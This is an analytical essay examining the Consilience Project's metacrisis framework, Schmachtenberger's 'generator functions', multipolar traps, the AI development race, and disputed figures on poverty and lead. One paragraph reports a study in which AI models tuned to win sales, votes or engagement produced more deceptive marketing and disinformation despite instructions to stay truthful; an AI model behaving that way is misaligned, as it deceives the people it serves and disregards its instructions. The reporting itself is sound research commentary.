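# The Consilience Project's metacrisis framework and the idea of generator functions

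## What the metacrisis is and where the framework is written down

The metacrisis is the set of interconnected global risks (ecological breakdown, large-scale war, dangerous technology, failing institutions), together with the underlying dynamics that, on this view, produce them. The best-known version of the idea comes from Daniel Schmachtenberger, a social philosopher who set it out on his website and in long podcast interviews, and from the Consilience Project, an online publication he helped found. Schmachtenberger calls the underlying dynamics "generator functions". He holds that a handful of them underlie almost every catastrophe humanity could cause, and that no civilization can make itself safe by dealing with the dangers one at a time.

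### Two wordings of the definition

The Consilience Project has defined the metacrisis in two ways. *About the Project*, in the version with a 2021 copyright notice, defines it as a group of "interlocking, interrelated problems": new technologies, geopolitical instability, an ecological crisis and dependence on global supply chains, all of which make civilization more fragile. By 2024 the Project had rewritten the passage, and it has kept the new wording since. The term now also covers "the common underlying dynamics that give rise to" these problems, and the Project offers the concept as "a unified theory" for making sense of the present world.

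The 2021 definition asked only that a solution take account of the drivers "of each one", so a reader could accept it and still believe that each problem has its own causes. The later definition includes the hypothesis that the problems share causes, so anyone who agrees that there is a metacrisis in this sense has already accepted that hypothesis. Few people would deny that the world faces several connected dangers, but the claim that these dangers have common causes needs separate evidence.

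### Generator functions and the argument built on them

A generator function, in Schmachtenberger's usage, is a social dynamic that keeps producing new risks. The term is unrelated to the generating function of mathematics. He explained the idea to the podcaster Jim Rutt in 2019, in a conversation preserved in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, which is rough and unrevised. A particular war or case of environmental destruction has some causes peculiar to it and others that recur across cases. His first example of a recurring cause is the perverse incentive, a reward for conduct that harms things people value or depend on. If farmed birds earn money and wild birds don't, farms will take over the wild land. A law may forbid one instance, but the reward remains for the next, and those who profit from it have the means to influence the law.

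The argument as a whole has four steps:

1. Humanity faces many catastrophic risks, among them climate change, the loss of species, a third world war, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence that escapes control.
2. These risks have a few causes in common.
3. Technology keeps raising the damage those causes can do. Earlier civilizations also collapsed, but the harm stayed local. A global civilization with weapons of mass destruction can damage the biosphere as a whole.
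4. Averting one disaster therefore only buys time before another arrives, and lasting safety requires a change in the causes themselves.

Schmachtenberger describes the situation as "overdetermined" because so many routes lead to disaster that closing one barely changes the outcome. He says a civilization that leaves the causes in place will "self-terminate", meaning that its own workings will eventually destroy it.

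The argument depends mostly on the claim that there are few causes. Schmachtenberger told Rutt that one could prove that three generator functions account for every such risk, but that the proof would take longer than they had, and he did not give it in the interview. Without that proof, the conclusion holds only for risks that do share causes, and the ordinary practice of treating risks one by one remains sensible for any others.

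### Polycrisis and existential risk

The claim of common causes also distinguishes the metacrisis from a polycrisis, in which several crises interact and make one another worse. For example, a war may raise the price of grain, and the higher price may bring down a government on another continent. This is a polycrisis even if the war and the government's weakness have nothing else in common. A metacrisis, in Schmachtenberger's sense, would also require an underlying cause that produced both the war and the government's weakness.

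*Metacrisis*, an overview of the concept in the newsletter The Wider Angle, describes other theorists who distinguish a metacrisis from a polycrisis by the inner side of the crises, meaning how people understand and respond to them. The overview also raises a problem with accounts that combine psychological, cultural, biological and ecological causes. Such accounts come close to the usual definition of a polycrisis, a system of related crises that people need to treat as a whole, so the term "metacrisis" adds little.

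Existential risk is a different kind of concept because it describes how bad an outcome would be, whatever its cause. In his 2019 talk *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord spoke of humanity's power to destroy itself "and all our potential, forever". Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant approach in the field defines existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of value, not by extinction as such, and they object to the ethical assumptions behind that definition. Under either definition, a researcher can estimate the chance of a nuclear war or a pandemic without any view on whether the two have a common source. Schmachtenberger treats existential and catastrophic risks as symptoms and generator functions as their causes. On the "Critical Factors" page of his site Civilization Emerging, he complains that separate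 groups study separate categories of risk while almost nobody studies what drives all of them.

### Where the word came from

The word "metacrisis" is older than Schmachtenberger's use of it. The overview in The Wider Angle starts with the Club of Rome, the think tank that later commissioned *The Limits to Growth*. In a founding document of 1970, the Club described a "problematique", or "meta-system of problems", which arises when people divide reality into closed, separate problems. "Metacrisis" itself is rare in academic databases before 2010, and the few uses are narrow. One article applied it to political stalemates in the Middle East. In 2011 Lane and van der Leeuw already used the term for a common root, arguing that the financial, energy and climate crises share a single origin in a "social meta-crisis", which they traced to the way society organizes innovation.

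A second source of the term is *Metatheory for the 21st Century*, a 2015 volume that came out of conferences between followers of Ken Wilber's integral theory and Roy Bhaskar's critical realism. Both schools try to fit many kinds of explanation into one scheme. The volume's introduction uses "metacrisis" rather than "polycrisis" in order to include meaning, worldview and psychology along with economics and ecology. Zak Stein, a philosopher of education who contributed a chapter, then used the term in his own field. By 2022 he was defining the metacrisis as four interwoven crises, of meaning, sense-making, capability and legitimacy, all of which concern what one generation passes on to the next.

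Stein and Schmachtenberger worked closely together, and *Metacrisis* attributes Schmachtenberger's adoption of the term to his connection with this circle. The dates are consistent with this, since his theory of generator functions came first and the word "metacrisis" appears neither in the short essay that introduced it nor in the 2019 interview with Rutt. However, the sociologist Brent Cooper (2019) already used "meta-crisis" when summarizing Schmachtenberger's ideas in *Rise of the Emergentsia*, a profile from July of that year. The framework thus joins a theory about incentives and competition to a name that others had used for something more inward, and writers on the subject still disagree about whether psychological or structural causes are more fundamental.

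### The texts

No single document sets out the whole framework. The most concise statement, and the one its followers quote, is Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, an essay of a few hundred words on Schmachtenberger's site. The essay is undated, but Cooper dates it to June 2018. A blog post of 25 July 2018, *Neurohacking an emergent system*, is consistent with that date. It links to a three-part podcast with Schmachtenberger under a garbled form of the same title, evidently the interviews that his site lists as Future Thinkers' *Solving The Generator Functions of Existential Risks*. The conversation with Rutt followed in 2019. It is much fuller and gives the reasoning that the essay leaves out, which Rutt made Schmachtenberger defend by arguing for carbon taxes and reformed democracy.

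The Consilience Project began during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Gurteen Knowledge Blog (2021) reported the launch of its website on 20 June 2021. It first focused on public sensemaking, or how a society works out what is true and what matters. Samo Burja, a member of the founding team, described three series in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 034*. "Foundations" essays set out social theory. "Situational assessments" covered concrete questions such as Taiwan or China's role in East Africa. "MetaNews" pieces followed a news story as it spread and changed; one examined the rumour that someone had planted pallets of bricks at Black Lives Matter protests.

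The essays from this period include *How to Mislead with Facts*, on how true statements can support false conclusions, and The Consilience Project's *Challenges to Making Sense of the 21st Century*, which warns of "epistemic nihilism", the feeling that nobody can know anything. Schmachtenberger had already connected these problems to nuclear war and species loss in 2019. He told Rutt that competitors gain by hiding information and spreading falsehoods, so people understand their situation less even as technology makes their choices more powerful. He called this another way to think about inevitable collapse.

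Two longer essays from the Consilience Project turn from information to technology in general. *Technology is Not Values Neutral* (2022) argues that tools change what their users value, and that designers should treat these effects as part of the design. *Development in Progress* (2024), the Project's longest work, criticizes the usual idea of progress for leaving out its side effects. Alex Randall, one of the editors, called it "more a small book" in Denizen's *Redefining Progress*. The Project's parent body, the Civilization Research Institute, has since published *Reality Check* (2025), a survey of failed attempts to improve the world, written for readers who already know the metacrisis framework.

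### Who runs the Project and who signs the essays

That parent body, the Civilization Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that works to prevent civilizational risks and improve social coordination. According to The Wider Angle's overview, Stein and Schmachtenberger co-founded both the Institute and the Project. On the Project's staff list, Schmachtenberger is responsible for "project strategy" and Stein for "editorial and strategy". Donations fund the work, and the Project promises to have no paywall or advertising and to take no money from anyone who wants a say in the content.

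The Consilience Project no longer publishes on a regular schedule. Randall attributes this to the early articles, which quickly found a large audience and brought a stream of requests to the small think tank behind them. The think tank's staff moved on to other projects, and the site shifted to publishing occasional large pieces.

The essays are unsigned. The Consilience Project gives four reasons: readers should judge the content and not the writer; writers can be truthful without fear for their careers; nobody has a motive to slant an article to make it popular; and the whole team supports every piece instead of each member favouring their own. The Institute takes full responsibility for the views expressed, and the Project warns that an article need not represent the view of each team member. An unsigned essay is therefore weak evidence of what Schmachtenberger thinks, even where the ideas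 resemble his. Outside statements add a little evidence. The Consilience Project's *Ending Nihilistic Design* records that Stein discussed the 2022 essay in public, and Jenny Stefanotti, the host of the Denizen podcast, introduced the 2024 paper as a reflection of Schmachtenberger's current thinking.

The interviews come from a small group of people connected to the Project. Its 2021 roster of team members and advisers included Rutt, Stefanotti and Nate Hagens. An episode of Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification, *Moving from Naive to Authentic Progress*, presented the progress paper before its release. Rutt told his listeners in the Burja episode that he was an adviser and would probably be gentler than usual. The interviews are good sources for what the framework holds, but the interviewers challenge it less than an unconnected critic would.

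### How many generator functions there are

The texts disagree about the list at the centre of the theory.

| Text | Date | Generator functions listed |
|---|---|---|
| Civilization Emerging, short essay | June 2018, according to Cooper | Win-lose competition multiplied by exponential technology; complicated systems that take over the complex systems they depend on |
| The Jim Rutt Show | 2019 | The same two, and the fact that breaking things is easier than building them |
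| Civilization Emerging, "Critical Factors" | Undated | Perverse incentives; broken feedback loops; win-lose dynamics multiplied by exponential technology; short-term incentives in decisions with long-term consequences; "etc." |

Exponential technology here means technology, such as AI or synthetic biology, whose power and reach grow at a compounding rate. A "complex" system, such as a forest or a body, can repair itself, unlike a "complicated" system, which is built.

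Schmachtenberger meant to count three in the Rutt interview. He said "these three generator functions" and went on to describe the two that he had not yet covered. The programme notes to Emerge's *Utopia or Bust*, another podcast interview, also refer to his three generator functions. In the short essay, which lists two, he looks for a cause beneath them. He writes that science has supplied a solid theory of causation, but nothing equally solid tells people how to choose, so game theory has filled the gap and led to both dynamics. On that account, there might be only one ultimate cause.

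The scope of the claim varies as well. The short essay covers "all (human induced)" existential and catastrophic risks, whereas "Critical Factors" covers "[almost] all" catastrophic risks. "Critical Factors" also lists volcanoes, solar storms and asteroids, which social arrangements don't cause, though technology can make their effects worse. Some of the variation is harmless, since perverse incentives and short-term incentives could both count as forms of win-lose competition. But Schmachtenberger told Rutt that solving the generator functions would be necessary and sufficient for a civilization that does not destroy itself. It can be sufficient only if the list of generator functions is complete, and a list that ends in "etc." is incomplete.

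The phrase "generator function" is used more on Schmachtenberger's site and in his interviews than by the Project. It does not appear in the body of *Technology is Not Values Neutral* or in the summary and introduction of *Development in Progress*, and the Project's definition of the metacrisis uses "common underlying dynamics" instead. One of the ideas does appear in the Project's work. Schmachtenberger explained the third item on his 2019 list by saying that human solutions tend to create worse problems because people define the original problem too narrowly. The Project made nearly the same claim in 2024, when it described climate change, nuclear war and species extinction as unintended results of attempts to solve other problems. In January 2025 the Civilization Research Institute went further and called the best practices for changing the world, in business, law, politics and elsewhere,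 "primary causes of the metacrisis".

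## Rivalry, multipolar traps and powerful technology

Win-lose competition multiplied by exponential technology appears on every version of Schmachtenberger's list of generator functions. On his site, Civilization Emerging, he puts the claim in one sentence: such games "self terminate". His interviews supply the reasoning, which has five steps:

1. People compete in groups, and a group can often get ahead by harming its rivals or something that everyone shares.
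2. Technology multiplies the harm each group can do. Rivals copy whatever works, so all of them grow more powerful.
3. Nobody can make the world give the technology up.
4. The world is finite and can absorb only so much harm.
5. Therefore either rivalry ends or civilization does.

He defines rivalry broadly. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said that a person, company or country plays a rivalrous game if it can win at the expense of an outgroup or of the commons, meaning shared resources such as fisheries or the air, even if it doesn't do harm every time. Nation states and private balance sheets both qualify. He told Future Thinkers that majority voting is rivalrous too. In his example, a proposed bridge would shorten some people's drive to work but kill owls that other people care about. The vote sets the two groups against each other, and nobody asks whether a different site would suit both. His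 claim that this kind of polarization has always ended in war goes too far, since many democracies have held such votes for generations without fighting over them.

The framework's claim about technology rests on a contrast with animals. Lions and gazelles are rivals too, but genes change slowly and mutations occur in both species, so as lions get faster, gazelles do too. Even the strongest lion is at most about twice as powerful as an average one. Humans improve their tools by thinking, which is far faster than other species can adapt. A head of state with nuclear weapons can kill millions of times more people than an ordinary citizen.

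The short essay claims that nobody can give the technology up, but supports this only with the image of a bag that the technology won't go back into. The underlying reason is a multipolar trap, in which whoever gives up a powerful technology loses to those who keep it.

### How a multipolar trap works

In a multipolar trap, competitors who each make their own best move all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The blogger Scott Alexander described the pattern in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", named after the devouring god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. People competing for one thing get a chance to gain an advantage by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the others must do the same or drop out. Everyone ends up in roughly the same relative position as before, but without what they sacrificed.

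Alexander imagines rats on an island who make art while food is plentiful. Once the island is full, the rats who give up art to look for food leave more survivors, until no rat makes art. He sees the same pattern in arms races, and in sweatshops whose owners would pay more if their rivals did. Spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination all limit such traps. Alexander expects technology to weaken the first three, so coordination would have to do more.

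In a simple example, two developers are building the same powerful technology, and each can be careful or rush. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better. Each cell lists developer A's payoff first.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by taking care. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by taking care. So A should rush whatever B does, and so should B. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Strictly speaking, this is not a win-lose game, in which one side's gain equals the other's loss, because the two payoffs add up to 6 when both are careful and only 4 when both rush. Both developers could therefore gain from an agreement.

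Repeating the choice can give developers a reason to stay careful. Suppose they face the same choice every year, and each counts next year's payoff at a weight *w* compared with this year's, the year after at *w*², and so on. Each stays careful until the other rushes, then rushes every year after that. Permanent care is worth 3/(1 − *w*) to each developer. A developer who rushes first gets 4 that year and 2 every year afterwards, which is worth 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Care is at least as good when *w* is 0.5 or more. That doesn't guarantee care, since two developers who expect each other to rush will still do so.

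The result also depends on how soon a developer notices that the other has rushed. If noticing takes two years, the rusher collects 4 twice and *w* must be at least about 0.71. If it takes five years, *w* must be at least about 0.87.

An irreversible victory removes the threat of retaliation. A developer who gains a permanent lead by rushing collects 4 every year instead of 3, so rushing is the better choice however much the developer values the future. Even a chance of such a victory weakens the incentive to take care. If a rush has a one-in-four chance of producing a permanent lead, *w* must reach about 0.67 for care to be worthwhile, and at an even chance no weight below 1 is enough. How hard it is to stop a real race therefore depends a good deal on whether a lead lasts.

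Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic, and that players who are 95% selfish instead of 100% can escape the trap. In the example, that much kindness helps only a little. A developer who values the rival's payoff at a twentieth of their own will still rush in a single round. If the game repeats, the weight they must put on the future to escape the trap falls from 0.5 to about 0.46. Kindness would help more where rushing brings a smaller advantage.

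### Phones, short videos and lobbyists

In its 2022 essay on technology and values, The Consilience Project argues that competition can make a new technology "effectively obligatory". Early mobile phones were an optional convenience, but going without a smartphone became a serious disadvantage as other people and services came to rely on it. The Project adds that any group that opts out of new technologies loses power to those that adopt them.

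Schmachtenberger gave an older example, as a thought experiment, to Nate Hagens on The Great Simplification in 2023. People who believe in the spirit of the buffalo can't easily castrate one and beat it all day to make it pull a plough. Neighbours who do grow more food, raise more children, survive bad years and win the wars. He said that history did not happen exactly this way anywhere.

In these two examples, a person without a smartphone loses convenience and perhaps work, while the people without the plough lose their land. Only losing land supports the claim that refusal is hopeless. The Amish, whom Schmachtenberger mentions as an extreme case of refusal, have done without many modern technologies for generations, though a state with a modern army protects them.

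In its 2024 essay on progress, The Consilience Project applies the idea of a multipolar trap to social media. From 2017, TikTok's short, highly engaging videos drew users away from Instagram and YouTube, which had to promote similar material to keep up. Users ended up with shorter attention spans and shallower, more polarized content. The pressure on the platforms is plausible, but the example does not fully show a trap. The Project says that everyone ends up worse off in such contests, yet the losses it describes fall on users. If the platforms gained from short video, they had no reason to want an agreement against it, and the harm to users is an ordinary externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the contest.

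Some experimental evidence suggests that competition for an audience rewards dishonesty. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* reproduces the abstract of a study in which researchers tuned AI models to win customers, voters or attention in simulated settings. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the researchers told the models to stay truthful. The experiment clearly shows the temptation to deceive, but it leaves open whether real competitors would all end up worse off.

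Law is the usual remedy, because it can restrain every competitor at once. A factory that dumps its waste in the river can undercut a cleaner one until the state fines dumping. The Consilience Project answers that firms also have a reason to influence the state. They employ lawyers to draft laws in their own interest and lobbyists to press for them. Political scientists call the result regulatory capture. The Project even says that ordinary Americans' opinions have "close to zero impact" on policy, while outcomes follow lobbying money and the views of economic elites.

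Even if that is true, it describes one country and doesn't show that law must fail. The same essay records that by 2021 every country had banned leaded petrol for most vehicles, though this took a century. Schmachtenberger's remarks to Hagens help explain such delays. A company that plays down the risks of its product reaches the market first and can spend its early revenue on lobbying, while a company that studies the risks, and perhaps decides not to build the product, has no such revenue.

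### Traps that people have escaped

In 2019 Rutt raised the main objection with Schmachtenberger directly. He argued that reformers could take money out of politics, make polluters pay for the damage they do, and learn from Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources. Rutt noted that her examples work even though they are surrounded by rivalrous economies. Schmachtenberger answered that such reforms were impossible in principle, because markets and governments of every form have structures that lead to these failures.

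Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) is evidence against such a general claim. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Farmers near Valencia, Spain, shared scarce irrigation water for centuries. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tend to have clear limits on who may use the resource, rules that the users can change, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small. She also described commons that failed. Her work shows that groups can escape these traps under certain conditions, most of which are easier to meet in a village than between great powers.

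The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that states can also escape a multipolar trap. Governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member state of the United Nations eventually joined. The treaty changed their incentives by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside and paying poorer countries to switch. It also counts against the premise that nobody can give up a useful technology, since almost everyone has stopped making CFCs even though the knowledge of how to make them survives. However, industry had substitutes to sell, and cheating could be detected from air samples. When emissions of one banned chemical rose again in the 2010s, scientists detected the increase this way and traced much of it to eastern China.

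Arms control has a more mixed record. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch, but the United States withdrew in 2019. Schmachtenberger accepts that agreement is a way out of a trap. In the conversation with Hagens, he cited mutually assured destruction, under which a country that strikes first is destroyed in return. In the example of the two developers, the threat of retaliation is equivalent to cutting the payoff for rushing alone from 4 to less than 3, so that each developer does best by taking care if the other does too.

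He replies that newer technologies make agreements harder to enforce. A national government can protect a forest because it has more force than the logging companies. States have no such authority above them, and each must wonder whether the others are secretly breaking the agreement. Biotechnology supports his argument. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it while running a large secret weapons programme. Biological weapons also need no missile silos, and small groups are increasingly able to use the tools of biology.

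AI is a less clear case. Anyone with a copy of a trained model can run it on suitable machines, but training the most powerful models takes huge data centres and specialized chips, which outsiders can count and inspect. An agreement on training would therefore be easier to check than a ban on using existing models.

### Does rivalry end in self-termination?

In a short essay, Schmachtenberger calls self-termination inexorable unless the generator functions are eliminated. Some arithmetic shows what that would take, using illustrative figures rather than estimates of the real danger.

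If the risk of destruction is 1% every year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. After five centuries it is below 1%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the yearly risk instead starts at 1% but halves every decade, the chance of surviving the first decade is about 90%, the second about 95%, and so on. Multiplied together, these chances level off at about 82%.

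Self-termination therefore follows only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough. A civilization has some chance of lasting for ever if its yearly risks, added up over all future years, come to a finite total. If the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the total is infinite and destruction is eventually certain. But that civilization still has about an 87% chance of lasting a million years, so a claim of eventual destruction means little without a timescale.

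Schmachtenberger would answer that technology raises the risk. He told Future Thinkers that exponentially growing harm must eventually exceed what the world can bear. That is true, but his premises establish only that the power to do harm is growing. Nuclear arsenals could kill hundreds of millions of people, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. His conclusion needs the further assumption that people won't restrain their use of power as fast as the power grows. If treaties and inspections can reduce the risk quickly enough, civilization can survive even if much rivalry remains.

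The arithmetic supports his point that removing one danger changes little when there are many. If ten independent dangers each carry a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance of surviving a century is about 37%, and removing one of them raises it only to about 41%. If the dangers share a cause, that cause would be a better target.

### AI as a race and as an accelerant

Schmachtenberger applies the argument to AI most fully in his conversation with Hagens, which organism.earth's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023) dates to 17 May 2023. The "superorganism" is Hagens's name for a world economy that pursues growth with nobody in charge.

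Schmachtenberger described the history of the AI companies as a multipolar trap. OpenAI began as a non-profit concerned with safety, partly because its founders feared that DeepMind was too far ahead. It then became a commercial competitor. (He called it a wholly owned subsidiary of Microsoft, which was in fact a major investor.) Some of its staff left to found Anthropic for safety reasons, took money from Google and ended up in much the same race. Each developer can reason that it should win because it will use the power well. Governments hold back from regulating because they want the economic growth and fear that China will not regulate.

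Hagens asked why a company would pursue a technology that might kill its own customers. Schmachtenberger compared this to the nuclear arms race, but he also gave a reason that has little to do with traps. People who think advanced AI will kill everyone tend not to build it, so the builders are mostly people who expect it to cure diseases and create abundance. They don't believe they are in a trap, so someone would have to convince them of the danger before they would agree to slow down.

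He also calls AI that serves ordinary human goals an "accelerant" of every other risk. An AI system that escaped human control would be a separate risk, like an engineered pandemic. Unlike a nuclear weapon, AI can help its owner improve weapons, drugs, propaganda, finance and the chips that run AI itself. A system that searches for medicines can also search for poisons. This is a sound reason to expect AI to raise other risks, but it is equally a reason to expect better defences, so his argument depends on harmful uses outpacing those defences. He thinks they will as long as competing companies and states choose the goals. Putting one authority in charge would invite tyranny, so he looks for a "third attractor" that avoids both outcomes.

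Others have continued the argument about whether anyone can stop the race. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology argues that AI companies are in a "race to the bottom". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby suggests that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country uses AI throughout its economy. If he is right, a technical lead is less likely to be decisive, and the case for rushing is weaker than Schmachtenberger assumes.

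Two researchers reached opposite conclusions about international agreement on AI in July 2026. In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a plan that includes a US-China deal to slow AI development. David Dalrymple argued in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026) that global coordination on safe AI is no longer plausible. He puts his hope in well-aligned AI systems that could recognize shared ideas of the good and form coalitions to defend them.

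## Extractive incentives and the side effects of progress

Schmachtenberger's second generator function is the takeover of complex living systems by the complicated ones that people build. It could threaten a civilization even if its members never competed. A tractor is complicated because it has many parts, and a broken axle stays broken until somebody replaces it. The soil beneath it is complex because its roots, worms, fungi and bacteria can rebuild it after damage without a plan. As farms, roads and factories spread, people rely more on equipment that needs constant upkeep, and fewer self-repairing systems remain to support that equipment.

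### Open loops, growth and fragility

The damage begins with what Schmachtenberger, in his short essay on Civilization Emerging, calls open loops. In a closed loop, the waste from one process becomes material for another. On a traditional mixed farm, much of the nitrogen in the crops returned to the fields as manure. A modern farm buys nitrogen fertilizer from a factory that depletes natural gas to make it, and sends its crops to distant cities. Much of the nitrogen accumulates in rivers and the sea.

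Growth makes both problems arrive sooner. Suppose a mineral reserve would last 1,000 years at today's rate of use. If use grows by 3% a year, the reserve lasts about 116 years. Recycling nine-tenths of the material extends that only to about 193 years, whereas without growth the same recycling would make the reserve last 10,000 years. This is why Schmachtenberger wants a closed-loop economy that doesn't need to keep growing. The calculation applies only to growth in material use. An economy can also grow by using less material for each dollar it earns, or by switching to more plentiful materials, and the short essay offers no evidence on how much growth these changes could support.

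In the last step, the whole arrangement becomes easier to break. If a factory needs 20 parts, and each arrives on time 99% of the time, all 20 arrive on time only about 82% of the time. But trade can also provide backups, and with two independent suppliers for every part, the figure rises to about 99.8%. In an endnote to its 2024 essay on progress, The Consilience Project similarly accepts that the world system is becoming more fragile in one sense but less fragile in another, because everyone has a stake in fixing it quickly.

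The distinction between complicated and complex systems also fits an economy less well than it fits a tractor. Nobody designed the world's food trade, and when one supplier fails, buyers look for another without waiting for instructions, so the trade is partly self-organizing and self-repairing by Schmachtenberger's criteria. His argument is stronger on depletion and waste, which people can measure, than on the fragility of built systems in general.

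### Why the costs go unpaid

In *Development in Progress*, The Consilience Project attributes the open loops to perverse incentives, whereas the short essay doesn't explain why people leave them open. Much of the world runs on rewards such as wages and profits, and whoever offers a reward tends to define the goal too narrowly. Anything outside that goal can suffer without affecting the reward.

Suppose two factories each spend $80 to make a tonne of fertilizer. A filter would cost $15 a tonne and prevent $40 of damage to fisheries downstream. At a market price of $90, the factory without a filter earns $10 a tonne, while the one with a filter loses $5 and eventually closes. The fishermen bear the damage, even though preventing it would have cost far less. A charge of more than $15 a tonne for the pollution would make the filter cheaper than polluting, provided that the factories couldn't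 lobby successfully against it.

Narrow measures help hide the loss. Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces, rises when the factory sells its fertilizer and may rise again when a town builds a plant to clean the water. The Project blames the habit of studying the world in parts, which encourages people to let one number stand for a whole, such as GDP for a society, body mass index for a body, or test scores for a mind. Profit isn't the only motive that leads people to overlook harm, and a tax on pollution would not correct the others. Stefanotti, whose Denizen podcast discussed the essay, pointed out that governments and charities also cause harm they overlook, because they too pursue narrow goals.

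### The progress narrative and the poverty figures

The Project uses the term "progress narrative" for the belief that technology, markets and science improve human life overall. It associates the belief with the writers Hans Rosling, Steven Pinker and Carl Sagan, and accuses its supporters of cherry-picking statistics. It says that people live longer, but that much of the gain comes from fewer infant deaths, and people may spend the extra years sick or lonely. More children go to school, but test results have fallen in many countries. The great powers have not fought one another directly since 1945, but deaths in armed conflict doubled in 2022.

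These are fair reasons to look at more than one statistic. But a fall in infant deaths is itself an enormous benefit, and the Project treats it mainly as a reason to be less impressed by the average. The Project is also selective. Its main text describes old people who are "often depressed and alone", but it concedes in its endnotes that recent studies of loneliness and depression among the elderly are inconsistent and show little change. The text also emphasizes the ways in which citizens of richer countries are less happy, although the Project concedes in another endnote that most data show them to be slightly happier.

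Poverty is the clearest test. The Project says that at a threshold of $6.85 a day "there has been almost no reduction in poverty over the last thirty years". Its source is a tweet by the economist Jostein Hauge, who called the World Bank's lower line of $2.15 "appallingly low" and suggested about $10. The Bank's 2024 report, *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet*, supports a version of the claim. It found that about 3.5 billion people lived on less than $6.85 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries, and that this number had barely changed since 1990.

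But the world's population grew from about 5.3 billion to 8.1 billion over the same period, so the share of people below the line fell from roughly two-thirds to 44%, and the number above it rose from about 1.8 billion to 4.6 billion. The Project's statement is right about the number of poor people but wrong about the share. Both measures are useful, since the number indicates how much hardship remains and the share is the likelihood that a person is poor.

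In June 2025 the World Bank revised its poverty lines to reflect newer price data. It raised the $6.85 line to $8.30 a day, and a little under half of humanity lives below it. It also raised the extreme poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day. The number of people below that line fell from about 2.3 billion (43% of humanity) in 1990 to about 0.8 billion (10%) in 2025.

The Project does the same over a longer period when it says that about as many people live in extreme poverty now as in 1800. The world then had about a billion people, most of them extremely poor by the usual estimates. The Project objects that such estimates overlook what people got without money, from their own plots and common land. Modern household surveys do put a value on home-grown food, so this objection is stronger against figures for 1800 than against those for 1990.

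### What would count as progress

The Consilience Project proposes that a change must "systematically identify and internalize its externalities as far as reasonably possible" to count as progress. Internalizing an externality means that whoever causes harm to others must prevent it or pay for it.

Elsewhere the Project goes further and asks that innovation be neutral or better for everything it touches, now and in the future. Almost nothing could meet that standard. Some anaesthetic gases, for example, fail it because they warm the climate, yet the Project says that few people would choose major surgery without anaesthetic. In another passage it accepts difficult trade-offs and asks only that people seriously balance the interests of everyone affected. This milder standard is more workable, but it requires weighing the benefits as carefully as the harms.

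The Project does acknowledge benefits of progress, such as central heating, the end of smallpox, and antibiotics that have saved millions of lives. It expects any successful future to use advanced technology, and says that nobody needs to discard what earlier generations built.

### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is the Project's opening example. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, solved the problem of engine knocking by adding a lead compound to the fuel. In 1979 alone, American cars released more than 200 million pounds of lead into the air. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Chen, Gazze and colleagues conclude in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (2025) that in the 1970s and 1980s at least half the world's population had enough lead in their blood to prompt action by today's standards.

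In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of poisoning from the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead, and scientists warned of a wider danger. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain the century of delay in phasing it out. The makers had a profitable product, and the people who breathed the exhaust had no way to charge them for the harm. This fits the Project's account of incentives very well.

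Its figures are less reliable. It says that, according to a 2015 assessment, humanity had lost nearly one billion IQ points to lead. The number evidently comes from *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022), which estimated a loss of 824 million points as of 2015. A later paper, *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*, makes clear that this estimate covers only the United States. The loss comes to about 2.6 points per American, and the total for humanity must be larger.

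The Project puts the toll for 2019 at 785 million IQ points lost among children under five and 5.5 million deaths from heart disease. Both figures trace back to a study by Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana, but their IQ estimate was 765 million points, with a range from 443 million to about 1.1 billion, as Healio (2023) reported. The range for deaths was 2.3 million to 8.3 million.

The estimate of deaths is also disputed. A well-established earlier figure, about 850,000 deaths in 2019, included only deaths that lead causes by raising blood pressure. According to WYSO (2023), Larsen and Sánchez-Triana added other routes, such as hardening of the arteries, and extended a model based on American data to the whole world. In that model, people with the average blood lead level of poorer countries are about 50% more likely to die of cardiovascular disease. The Center for Global Development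 asked whether such a large effect is consistent with evidence from natural experiments, since people with more lead in their blood may differ in other ways that shorten their lives.

The Project's figures for lead deaths conflict. An endnote puts deaths from lead and asbestos together at 755,000 a year. Subtracting the 255,000 that the main text assigns to asbestos leaves 500,000 for lead, about a tenth of the 5.5 million given a few paragraphs earlier.

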